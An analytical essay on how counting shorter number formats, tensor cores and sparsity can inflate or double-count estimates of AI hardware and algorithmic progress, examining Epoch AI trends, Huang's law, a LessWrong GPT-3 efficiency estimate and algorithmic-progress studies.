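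Epoch AI's averages use tensor-core figures for only 7 chips in TF32 and 8 in FP16, and INT8 figures for 10. Epoch AI excluded chips that ran no faster in the shorter format, on the grounds that they lacked dedicated circuits for it. Dividing one average by another can therefore mislead. For example, dividing the averages of 13 and 8 gives a speedup of 1.6 times from 16 to 8 bits, but the speedup on the H100 is 2 times.

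Epoch AI cautions that shorter number formats are not the only cause of these speed-ups. Chip makers also introduced new instructions for multiplying matrices, compressed data in hardware and removed unnecessary buffers, and the H100 added faster memory access. NVIDIA probably also optimised the H100 more for the short formats than for FP32.

The data table behind Epoch AI's current trend lists both ordinary FP16 and tensor-core FP16, so the two main causes can be roughly separated. The figures below are in trillions of operations per second.

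| Chip | Ordinary FP32 | Ordinary FP16 | FP16 on tensor cores | Total speed-up over FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 31 | 120 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19 | 78 | 310 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 130 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | 62 | Unclear | 2,200 | 35 |

On the V100, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and moving to tensor cores multiplies it by about 4. On the H100, the same two steps give factors of about 2 and 7.6. The A100 is an exception because its ordinary circuits run FP16 four times as fast as FP32. The H100's 30-fold speed-up from FP32 to INT8 combines a factor of about 4 from shorter numbers with a factor of about 7 from tensor cores.

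The total speed-up also changes from chip to chip. Between the H100 and the B200, tensor-core FP16 speed rose 2.2-fold while ordinary FP32 speed fell slightly. A forecaster who measured progress only in ordinary FP32 would conclude that the newer chip was slower. AI Impacts suggested in 2020 that FP16 was getting cheaper faster than FP32 partly through "catching up", as designers gave 16-bit arithmetic more of the chip, and that this need not reflect fundamental technological progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues see the same trade-off in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI does not. Its peak speed on NVIDIA's best GPUs has fallen since 2022.

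### How a one-off step becomes a growth rate

Suppose a hardware series uses FP32 speeds at the start of a seven-year period and INT8 speeds at the end, and the change of format and circuits makes the last chip 30 times faster than it would be in FP32. Spread evenly over the period, this gain multiplies the annual growth factor by 30^(1/7), or about 1.63. If speed in a fixed format grows 36% a year, speed in the mixed series grows by a factor of 1.36 × 1.63, or about 2.2, each year.

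The 63% annual rate depends as much on the length of the period as on the chips. If no similar step follows in the next seven years, the same factor of 30 averages only 28% a year over the full fourteen.

Fitting a regression line can exaggerate the effect further. Let *h* be the logarithm of the step and *T* the length of the period. If the data points lie evenly across the period and the step comes after a fraction *p* of it, an ordinary least-squares fit adds

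6*p*(1 − *p*) × *h*/*T*

to the annual growth rate in logarithms. Comparing only the first and last chips adds *h*/*T*. The fitted line gives the step 1.5 times this weight when it falls in the middle of the period and hardly any weight when it falls near either end. For the 30-fold step, a fit with the step halfway through adds 107% a year instead of 63%.

This may explain much of the disagreement between Del Sozzo and colleagues, who find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, and Epoch AI, which finds 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that FP16 circuits and then tensor cores raised 16-bit speed by roughly an order of magnitude. These arrived in 2016 and 2017, a little past the middle of an eighteen-year series. By the formula, a tenfold step at that point raises the annual growth factor by about 21%. Dividing their growth factor of 1.62 by 1.21 leaves 1.34, or 34% a year, which is close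 to Epoch AI's figure. The calculation is rough because the chips are not evenly spread, the step came in two parts, and the two samples differ. But it suggests that the underlying trends may be much closer than the two estimates.

Gains of this kind cannot continue for long. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, gaining another factor of 30 from shorter numbers alone would take nearly five halvings, which would reduce an 8-bit format to about a quarter of a bit per number. A chip that already computes in 4 bits can gain at most another factor of 4, because two halvings bring it to one bit. The factor of 7 from tensor cores is also limited, because it depends on giving more of the chip to matrix multiplication, which can take up at most the whole chip.

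Halving the number of bits does not always double speed, so how much more speed lower precision can add is somewhat uncertain. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because speed usually doubles with each halving, but they note that NVIDIA's B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8 (14,000 trillion operations per second against 4,500 trillion). Even if each halving tripled speed, the gains would end after two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 bit.

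Better ways of encoding numbers could make very short formats more usable. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has proposed storing the logarithm of each value. The largest rounding error is about 9% in a 4-bit logarithmic format, compared with 33% for 4-bit integers. He has also proposed giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. These ideas may let developers use 4-bit arithmetic where they now need 8 bits, which would bring forward some of the remaining gain without changing how many times the number of bits can still be halved.

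### Huang's law

NVIDIA's claims about its own progress mix number formats more freely than any of the series above. People often call these claims "Huang's law", after Jensen Huang, its chief executive. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt credits the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column with spreading it.

Sources give different rates for Huang's law. The column quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* describes AI chip performance as more than doubling every two years, or growing more than 41% a year. According to Epoch AI, Huang's own version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. Epoch AI found that this greatly overstated the historical trend in GPU price-performance. NVIDIA has since claimed a thousandfold gain in ten years, and later the same gain in eight.

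The ten-year claim comes from a chart in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally's 2023 keynote at Hot Chips. The chart shows how fast a single chip can run trained models, measured in INT8 operations, but its first figure, for the K20X of 2012, is 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second. The chart moves to FP16 with the P100, to tensor cores with the V100 and to INT8 with the Quadro RTX 8000. The figures for the A100 and the H100 both include the doubling from sparsity. Dividing the H100's 4,000 trillion by the K20X's 3.94 trillion gives about 1,000.

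The same two chips give very different growth rates if the H100's figure changes and the K20X stays at 3.94 trillion in FP32:

| H100 figure used | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the K20X | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 | 17 | 33% |
| TF32 on tensor cores | 495 | 126 | 62% |
| BF16 on tensor cores | 989 | 251 | 74% |
| FP8 on tensor cores | 1,979 | 502 | 86% |
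| FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 1,005 | 100% |

The first row is close to the fixed-format speed trends that Epoch AI reports, and the last row is Huang's law. Most of the apparent discrepancy between them therefore comes from the choice of format, circuits and sparsity, and little from the choice of chips.

Dally divides the thousandfold gain into four factors that multiply together: about 16 from number representation, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing processes and 2 from sparsity. Complex instructions are commands that do many operations at once, including those of the tensor cores, so the chip uses less energy fetching and decoding commands. StatNano (2023) quotes Dally as telling the audience that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation".

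The factor of 16 in Dally's slides is much larger than the factor of 4 that NVIDIA's H100 specifications show for shorter numbers. The slides don't derive the 16, but it may refer to the multiplier circuits. Another table in the slides lists 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of 15.5. This fits the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, but a whole chip does not speed up by as much as its multipliers shrink.

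An updated version of the breakdown does not follow the square rule. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extends the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 with sparsity, and claims a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. He raises the factor for number representation from 16 to 32, so the first two halvings count for a factor of 4 each and the third for a factor of 2. He also raises the factor for manufacturing from 2.5 to 3 and adds a factor of 2 for die size, because the B200 joins two of the largest dies that manufacturers can make.

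On Dally's chart, the B200 is five times as fast as the H100. He attributes a factor of 2 to the move to FP4, 2 to the second die and 1.2 to manufacturing, which multiply to 4.8. A developer who trains in 16 bits on both chips gets 2.2 times the peak speed from twice as many dies, or about 1.1 times per die. The extra silicon also costs money, so its share of the speedup may not improve price-performance.

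The timing of the 4-bit gain is also questionable. An earlier version of the slides, hosted by ACM, shows that the A100 could already perform 2,496 trillion INT4 operations per second with sparsity, but Dally's chart uses its INT8 speed of 1,248 trillion. Measuring both chips in 4 bits gives an 8-fold gain from the A100 to the B200, compared with 16-fold on the chart. FP4 is more useful than INT4 for some purposes, which may be why the chart leaves out INT4, but a series that always used the lowest-precision format available would include the step to 4 bits by 2020.

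Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the eight-year claim, which NVIDIA presented at the Computex trade show in 2024. NVIDIA compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. From these figures, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest trend in their own data. They object that the claim uses only five chips or chip generations and mixes 16-bit with 4-bit arithmetic. They call the mixing "questionable" as a description of past progress and wrong as a basis for forecasts, since number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

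Roughly a factor of 4 in the thousandfold gain comes from the step from 16 to 4 bits, if each halving of the bit width doubles the speed, and another factor of 2 comes from sparsity. Dividing the gain by 8 leaves a factor of about 130, or growth of 84% a year. This is still faster than Del Sozzo and colleagues' own trends, partly because the P100 had no tensor cores and the B200 has two dies.

Their objection to forecasting with the mixed series seems right insofar as the forecast runs beyond the few remaining halvings. Their objection to using the series as a historical record is weaker, because a developer who moved from FP16 to FP8 did get more operations per dollar. A forecast built on an operation-based estimate also needs a hardware series that includes that gain. Dally's chart is a poor guide to training because it covers running trained models, where short formats and sparsity are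 easier to use.

A forecaster who instead combines Huang's law with a time-based estimate of algorithmic progress counts the precision gain twice. Dividing the thousandfold gain by Dally's factor of 16 probably removes too much, because the shorter number formats themselves speed up an H100 by at most a factor of 4. Dividing by 4 lowers hardware growth from 100% to 74% a year, while dividing by 16 lowers it to 51%. The correction should be larger if the time-based estimate also includes the move from ordinary circuits to tensor cores, because the thousandfold gain includes that speed-up too.

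## A GPT-3-level training run split into operations and hardware time

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates what OpenAI would need to train a model as good as GPT-3, its 2020 language model, about four years later. The estimate is about 170 times fewer operations and about 414 times less chip time than the original run. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2.5, which combines higher utilisation with an unstated amount of FP8 training.

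### Two ways to divide effective compute

The post describes two ways to split the growth in effective compute between two models. The first uses operations:

effective compute growth = growth in operations performed × fall in operations required

The second uses hardware:

effective compute growth = growth in equivalent chip-hours × fall in equivalent chip-hours required

An equivalent chip-hour is an hour on one chip, weighted by the chip's peak throughput in 16-bit arithmetic. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, the A100 at 312 trillion and the H100 at 989 trillion, so an hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 V100-hours. The weighting ignores price, and the author acknowledges that it also ignores differences in networking.

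The two accounts differ for two reasons. A chip that waits for data uses chip-hours without performing operations, and a chip that switches to FP8 performs the same operations in fewer hours. The author combines both effects into one factor, hardware efficiency, which is the number of operations performed per equivalent chip-hour. Higher hardware efficiency raises the number of operations performed in the first account and lowers the number of chip-hours required in the second. Each account counts this factor once, so both give the same total. Multiplying the growth in operations by the fall in chip-hours required counts hardware efficiency twice.

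Double counting can happen without a change of number format, as a comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-4 shows. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for about 95 days. On that basis, GPT-4 took an estimated 40 times as many equivalent chip-hours as GPT-3 and 68 times as many operations. Operations grew 1.7 times as much as chip-hours because utilisation rose from about 20% to a reported 34%. Suppose that algorithms had meanwhile become 10 times as efficient in operations, and therefore 17 times as efficient in chip-hours. Effective compute would have grown 680-fold, whether calculated as 68 × 10 or as 40 × 17. Multiplying 68 by 17 gives 1,156, which counts the better utilisation twice.

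The ratio also helps check the inputs. The author estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra took 85 times as many equivalent chip-hours to train as GPT-3 and 287 times as many operations. Those figures imply a utilisation of about 66%, compared with the 46% the author cites for PaLM, an earlier Google model, so at least one of the Gemini figures is probably wrong.

An algorithmic improvement can reduce training time by less than it reduces operations. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) compares a standard translation model with a newer design that is slightly more accurate and needs 1.6 times fewer operations. On eight P100 GPUs, training time fell by a factor of only 1.1, from 3.5 days to 3.2, because each GPU performed 4.7 trillion operations per second on the newer model and 6.7 trillion on the older one. On Google's TPU v2 chips,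 the time fell by a factor of 1.3.

### The GPT-3 arithmetic

The post's starting point is that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million V100-hours. Multiplying chips, peak throughput, seconds and utilisation gives the number of operations:

10,000 × (125 × 10¹²) × (14.8 × 86,400) × 0.196 ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

This does not independently check the operation count, because the author calculated the 19.6% utilisation by dividing 3.14 × 10²³ operations by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. Patterson and colleagues provide a better check with a measured speed of 24.6 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 19.7% of the 16-bit peak.

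GPT-3 did not train mainly in FP32, since its measured speed exceeds the V100's FP32 peak of 15.7 trillion operations per second. The gain from moving from 32 to 16 bits therefore came before the period the post covers. After GPT-3, only a move to 8 bits or fewer could add a precision gain.

For the later run, the author imagines a cluster of 1,264 H100s, which has the same total 16-bit peak as 10,000 V100s. Training GPT-3 on it with no other improvement would still take 14.8 days. Dividing by 414 reduces this to 51 minutes, or about 1,080 H100-hours. The operations required fall to 3.14 × 10²³ / 170, or about 1.8 × 10²¹. To perform that many in 51 minutes, the cluster would have to run at about 48% of its 16-bit peak, 2.4 times GPT-3's utilisation. This 2.4 is the hardware-efficiency factor again, slightly below the author's central value of 2.5 because 170 and 414 are medians of two simulated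 distributions.

### Six judgments and no training run

This model is hypothetical. The author chose a probability distribution for each of six kinds of improvement, then repeatedly drew a value from each and multiplied the values together. The table gives 80% intervals, except for mixture of experts, which has a 90% interval.

| Improvement since GPT-3 | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Newer network design and training recipe | 2.5 | 1.25–6 |
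| Mixture of experts (only part of the network processes each word) | 2.5 | 1.25–5 |
| OpenAI's unpublished methods | 3.5 | 1.5–13 |
| A smaller network trained on more text | 3.0 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Better training text | 2.2 | 1–6 |
| Hardware efficiency | 2.5 | 1.7–3.3 |

The first five factors reduce the number of operations required and together give the estimate of 170. Including hardware efficiency raises it to 414. Hardware efficiency has the narrowest range of the six and is based on reported utilisation figures. The factor for unpublished methods is largely a guess from clues such as OpenAI's price cut for GPT-4 Turbo.

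The author calls the method "very unsophisticated" and admits to not being a machine-learning practitioner. Multiplying the improvements together also assumes that they do not interfere with each other. The author tried to allow for this by estimating each factor as if the others were already in place, and also discounted gains shown only in small models. The simulation gives a 27% chance that the total gain exceeds 1,000. A mistaken factor of 2 for precision is small compared with that uncertainty, but it always raises the estimate and can recur with each new format.

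The post reports annual rates of 3.6× for operations and 4.3× for hardware. The operations rate matches a 170-fold gain over four years. The hardware rate looks slightly too low, because a 414-fold gain over the same four years is 4.5× a year.

Measured comparisons exist for smaller models. Willison (2026) relays that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and about $73 to match in January 2026. Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 on Google's TPU v3 to about 24 on the H100, and the hourly price per chip fell from $8 to $3. This is good evidence about cost, but the fall in chip-hours reflects both faster chips and better training methods.

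*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* does separate operations from time, using records from the NanoGPT speedruns, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Most of the time saved between 2024 and 2026 came from performing fewer operations. The split is similar in the GPT-3 estimate, where hardware efficiency accounts for about 15% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the speedruns are only a loose comparison, because small runs avoid much of the communication between chips that slows large ones.

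### How FP8 entered the estimate

The author bases the hardware-efficiency factor of 2.5 mainly on utilisation. PaLM reached 46%, and the company MosaicML reached 40% on 512 H100s. FlashAttention 2, a faster program for the part of a language model that relates words to one another, was claimed to reach 72% on small models. But the author expected mixture-of-experts designs to lower utilisation because they need more memory. The range of 1.7 to 3.3 corresponds to running at 33% to 65% of the 16-bit peak.

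The author also describes FP8 as a way to raise hardware efficiency, noting that Inflection AI, a model developer, had trained in FP8 and that the cloud company Lambda Labs had reported 60% higher training efficiency from it. But FlashAttention 2 did not yet support FP8 training, so developers had to choose between two gains of roughly similar size. The author gave FP8 no factor of its own, so readers cannot work out its share of the 2.5.

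Two runs would fit the central estimate equally well. One trains entirely in 16 bits at 49% of peak, so the 2.5 includes no precision gain. The other would reach about 31% of peak in 16 bits, close to the figure reported for GPT-4, but gets Lambda Labs' 60% gain from FP8, so the 2.5 includes a factor of 1.6 from precision.

The upper limit on the factor suggests that the author was thinking mostly of the first case. The author cut the distribution off at 4.7 to keep utilisation from exceeding 100%, although by this arithmetic the limit should be about 5.1. Either limit makes sense only for 16-bit training, because an FP8 run could exceed 100% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The cut-off hardly changes the result, since it lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

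A comment below the post shows how easily precision gains can be miscounted as savings in operations. The commenter defines training efficiency by the number of operations needed to predict text equally well, then lists moving from FP32 to BF16, and then to an effectively 6-bit format, as another potential win. Lower precision saves chip time, not operations, so it does not belong on that list. GPT-3 had also already made the first of these moves.

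### Adding the 8-bit peak

The estimate holds as long as forecasters use the 414 figure with the 16-bit equivalence used to calculate it. It can go wrong if they measure newer chips by their fastest format. The H100's FP8 peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so by that measure one H100 would count as 15.8 V100s instead of 7.9.

Suppose that OpenAI replaced each of GPT-3's V100s with an H100, again trained for 14.8 days, and used all the improvements in the post. The possible calculations of the growth in effective compute are these:

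| Hardware or operations factor | Fall in requirements | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed, 19.3 | Operations, 170 | 3,280 |
| 16-bit-equivalent chip-hours, 7.9 | Chip-hours, 414 | 3,280 |
| Chip-hours weighted by the FP8 peak, 15.8 | Operations, 170 | 2,690 |
| Chip-hours weighted by the FP8 peak, 15.8 | Chip-hours, 414 | 6,550 |
| Operations performed, 19.3 | Chip-hours, 414 | 7,980 |

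The first two rows are the post's two accounts, and they agree. The third row does not double count, but it is too low because it keeps utilisation at 19.6%, while the run in the first two rows would use about 24% of the FP8 peak.

The fourth row is too high, by an amount that depends on what the 2.5 includes. If the run already uses FP8 to reach its hardware efficiency, the true figure is 3,280, and the product is twice that because it counts the FP8 gain twice. If the run stays in 16 bits, the product is also twice the true figure, but because it includes a gain the run never used, which isn't double counting. If later software instead lets OpenAI add FP8 to a 16-bit run that is already efficient, Lambda Labs' 60% gain would make the true figure about 5,240, and the fourth row would be only 25% too high.

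The result of this error can look reasonable. At 15.8 V100s per H100, a cluster of 632 H100s appears equivalent to the original 10,000 V100s. To finish in 51 minutes, each H100 would have to perform about 950 trillion operations per second, or 96% of its 16-bit peak. The same speed is 48% of the FP8 peak, which looks ordinary.

The fifth row makes a larger error without mentioning FP8 at all, the same one as in the GPT-4 example.

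### Epoch AI's hardware specialisation parameter

The post compares these estimates with Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts when AI might bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to the post, the model's standard settings assume that algorithmic efficiency in language models grows about 2.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency about 1.35-fold, including the effect of new number formats. Over four years, algorithmic progress alone multiplies efficiency by 28, and the two together multiply it by 93.

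Epoch AI calls the second parameter hardware specialisation. It covers parallelism, memory optimisation, "quantization" (the use of shorter number formats) and other ways of adapting chips to particular workloads. Its values come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The model expresses the annual gain as a power of ten, and the mean exponent of about 0.13 gives the factor of 1.35. The median exponent of 0.10 gives 1.26 a year, which would lower the four-year total from 93 to about 71. 80% of the draws fall between roughly 1.1 and 1.8 a year.

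Unlike the post, Epoch AI puts this parameter on the hardware side. The parameter multiplies a projection of GPU speed, and the model combines the result with spending to estimate the operations available each year. It then applies algorithmic progress as a separate factor, based on the number of operations needed for image classification.

The projection of GPU speed comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which models 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It measures peak throughput in "FP32, excluding tensor cores", so the number format is the same throughout the series. It attributes nearly all progress to smaller transistors and more processing cores, and projects that both will reach their limits between 2027 and 2035. Neither this series nor the algorithmic estimate includes the speed-up from shorter number formats. The specialisation parameter adds that speed-up once,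 along with the gain from tensor cores, so the model as built does not double count it.

Epoch AI caps the total gain from specialisation at a factor of 250, which would take about 18 years to reach at a factor of 1.35 a year. The published formula takes the larger of 250 and the projected gain, which would apply the full 250 from the start. The text describes a limit, so the formula presumably should take the smaller. Faster chip progress also shortens the assumed service life of a GPU, from three years at 30% growth a year to about 1.4 years with the further factor of 1.35 from specialisation. The shorter life causes a one-off loss of about half the operations per dollar.

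A forecaster who uses the figure of 93 outside the model risks double counting. It includes a factor of 3.3 from four years of specialisation, and so does the model's projection of available operations, so multiplying the two counts that factor twice. The correct figure to use with that projection is 28, which excludes specialisation.

Combining the 93 with the post's equivalent chip-hours creates a subtler overlap. From the V100 to the H100, ordinary FP32 speed rose about 4.3-fold, while 16-bit tensor-core speed rose 7.9-fold. The post's equivalence counts the whole 7.9-fold gain as hardware. The specialisation parameter is meant to add gains like the extra factor of 1.9 to an FP32 series, so the 93 may already include some of that factor. The post only compares the 93 with the growth in chip-hours, but multiplying the two would overstate progress. The size of the error is unclear because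 Epoch AI starts the parameter in 2022, while the post applies it to the years since GPT-3.

A forecaster who replaces the FP32 projection with a lowest-format series but keeps the full 1.35 would also double count precision gains, inflating the forecast by up to a factor of 3.3 over four years. Removing the 1.35 entirely would leave out gains from better parallelism and memory use, which a peak-speed series does not include. The poll produced one number for all of these gains, so the model gives no way to remove only the part due to precision.

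## Algorithmic progress measured in operations, in time and in money

The speed-up from a shorter number format counts as algorithmic progress in estimates measured in time or money, but not in those measured in operations. Between them, the main published estimates use all three units.

### Operations needed to predict text

The usual figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a regression to about 230 of them. For each model the regression uses the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values in the network), the number of tokens *D* (words or parts of words) in the training text, the publication date, and the loss *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. With *t* for the years since a reference date, the model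 is

*L* = (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−*at*) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−*bt*)

The first term is the error from too small a network, and the second is the error from too little text. Both shrink over time even if *N* and *D* stay the same, and the regression counts this shrinkage as algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues convert the shrinkage into operations. If the first term falls at rate *a*, the effect is the same as *N* growing at rate *a*/α. Likewise, a fall in the second term at rate *b* is equivalent to *D* growing at rate *b*/β. Their fitted values are *a* = 0.004, α = 0.068, *b* = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so the effective number of parameters grows by about 0.06 a year on a logarithmic scale and the effective amount of text by 0.90. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Their reported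 median, which comes from refitting the model to resampled data, is 8.4 months. Errors in *a* and *b* tend to offset each other, which makes the split between parameters and text unreliable but their combined effect easier to estimate.

In the published version, Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute halves about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to progress of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×. The preprint gave a narrower 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the preferred model alone.

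The regression has no variable for number format. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If its developer had trained it in 8 bits instead of 16, the run would have finished sooner, but *N*, *D* and the date would be the same. Rounding might raise the loss slightly, which would make algorithms look slightly worse. If the developer instead used the time saved to train on 32 billion tokens, the loss would fall, but the regression would attribute the improvement to the larger *D*. Either way, the speed-up does not count as algorithmic progress.

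Lower precision can affect the estimate indirectly, by saving memory. Shorter numbers take up less space, which lets developers train on longer passages, and models predict text better when given more context. Since the regression does not control for context length, its estimate of algorithmic progress would include that improvement. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Lower precision probably accounts for only a small part of this, because developers also found ways to handle long passages with less memory, such as FlashAttention.

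Multiplying this estimate by the growth in operations performed therefore counts the precision gain only once. Ho and colleagues do this for 2014 to 2023, multiplying a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain by a roughly million-fold increase in operations to get a combined gain of 22 billion-fold. Faster 16-bit arithmetic helped developers achieve the increase in operations, but it did not directly raise the estimate of algorithmic gain.

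A forecaster can miss the precision gain when converting the rate of algorithmic progress into a number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates the 3× annual rate with a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. This follows if each H100 performs the same number of operations per second in both years. If the developer had also moved from BF16 to FP8 and gained the factor of 1.52 from the earlier example, training would need 9 × 1.52 = 13.7 times fewer chips, or about 730, and a verification scheme designed to detect clusters of 1,000 would miss the cluster.

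### What experiments find behind the 22,000

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how many more operations it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others described in the literature add less than another factor of 10.

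Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Transformers, the design behind current language models, improve faster with scale than the LSTM networks they replaced. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

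This leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. The move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic does not explain any of this gap, because the 22,000 does not include the resulting speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the operations needed for the same performance. Lower precision has a gain of about 1, or a little less if rounding means more training. Improvements they did not test and errors in the original estimate are more plausible explanations for the gap. They also relay an argument by Whitfill that the original estimate may be about ten times too high, because newer models also tend to be larger.

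The experiments also give a separate reason to be careful when multiplying gains. Together, the tested improvements gave a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, but multiplying their individual effects gives 21.7. Multiplying therefore overstates progress by a factor of 2.7, a larger error than counting one halving of precision twice.

### From predicting text to passing tests

A newer operation-based estimate measures performance on practical tests instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D* and is 50% when the two are equal. Researchers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark.

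Among models with similar capability, the compute required falls by 2× to 400× a year, with a median around 10×. The paper calls this direct estimate unreliable, and its results higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The higher rate could reflect progress outside pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than faster progress within it. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect later training and reasoning at the time of use. The 2025 data include models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

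Precision has no direct effect on this estimate either. But it can affect the compute figures if an analyst has to infer operations from chip-hours because the developer has not published the size of the model or its training data.

### Does an operation count include faster software?

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* claims to capture some gains in speed. It estimates that the compute required for image classifiers halves about every nine months, compared with 16 months in Hernandez and Brown. It gives two reasons for the faster rate, one of which is that its method includes "software-for-hardware" improvements. These include NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, which run standard operations faster, and newer tools such as DeepSpeed and Triton. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, so those networks may also have benefited from these tools.

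This explanation does not fit how either study measures compute. Both count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time, so the speedup would not appear as progress in either study. Better software could reduce the number of operations if it also came with better default settings that let a network learn in fewer passes through the data, but that gain is separate from faster execution.

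The claim holds for some data, but only because of measurement error. An appendix gives the same two ways to estimate compute that OpenAI used in 2018, counting operations directly or inferring them from chip time, and often assumes 30% utilisation for the second. Suppose a better library raises true utilisation from 30% to 45%. Training time falls by a third, so an analyst who still assumes 30% concludes that the run performed a third fewer operations, and the regression counts the faster software as a better algorithm.

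The same error can mix precision gains into estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose that a run on a V100 takes 100 hours in FP32, and that the same number of operations takes 50 hours in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. If the analyst multiplies both times by the V100's FP32 peak, the second run seems to need half as many operations, and the precision gain counts as algorithmic progress. If the analyst instead uses the 16-bit peak for the second run, which is eight times as high, that run seems to need four times as many operations, and algorithms appear to have got worse.

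This probably affects few of the image classifiers. According to the paper, its compute figures come from each network's design, the size of its dataset and the number of passes, so its estimate is mostly a true operation count and mostly excludes the effects of faster software and shorter number formats.

The paper's second reason is that Hernandez and Brown used an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, and that easy targets make progress look slower. This is true in general, but it does not explain the gap either. In the appendix, the estimated halving time is 0.67 months for a target of 88% accuracy and 7.7 months for a target of 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level by the stricter measure that allows only one guess. Even 7.7 months is well below Hernandez and Brown's 16. The simplest explanation may be statistical noise, because the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate runs from 3.6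 to 25.4 months and so includes 16.

### Elapsed time on fixed chips

The NanoGPT speedruns measure time directly. Each run uses eight H100s and ends when the model's loss on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, and a second track starts from a 350-million-parameter model. The chips are always the same, so every gain comes from the training program. Moving part of the work to a lower-precision format would count as progress if the model still reached the target.

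The speedrun analysis mentioned earlier splits these gains in two ways. First, it used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assign each record to a single category based on its most important change. Changes to the network's design contributed the most. The method is rough because many records combine several changes but get only one label.

The second split compares elapsed time with the estimated number of operations. Between 2024 and 2026, everything that saved time without saving operations, including lower precision, better utilisation and faster software, contributed a combined factor of about 1.1. The total speed-up was about 30-fold, so this is around 3% of it on a logarithmic scale. The difference between time and operations is larger on the second track, but most of the progress there also came from performing fewer operations.

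For this competition, counting precision gains as algorithmic progress makes almost no difference. This result does not carry over easily to other training runs. The competition started from a heavily optimised 2024 program that already included earlier gains from software and shorter formats. The model is also small, and according to the analysis, many improvements in memory use and communication matter mainly for much larger models. The operation counts are estimates made with the help of AI models.

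The saving in operations is about 30-fold, or 1.6× a year over 2019 to 2026. The period starts in 2019 because the starting model matches the smallest version of GPT-2, which was released that year. This rate is much slower than the 2.8× a year that Ho and colleagues found, but the competition holds the training data fixed. Adding a gain of roughly tenfold from better data and better use of it raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year. Data and scale explain the difference between these estimates much better than precision does.

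The analysis also compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, up to $50,000, with the $672 cost of a 2024 replication to identify earlier gains. It divides the 74-fold fall in cost by about 11 for cheaper hardware and 3 for fewer operations. This leaves a factor of 2.25 for better utilisation and other gains that did not reduce operations.

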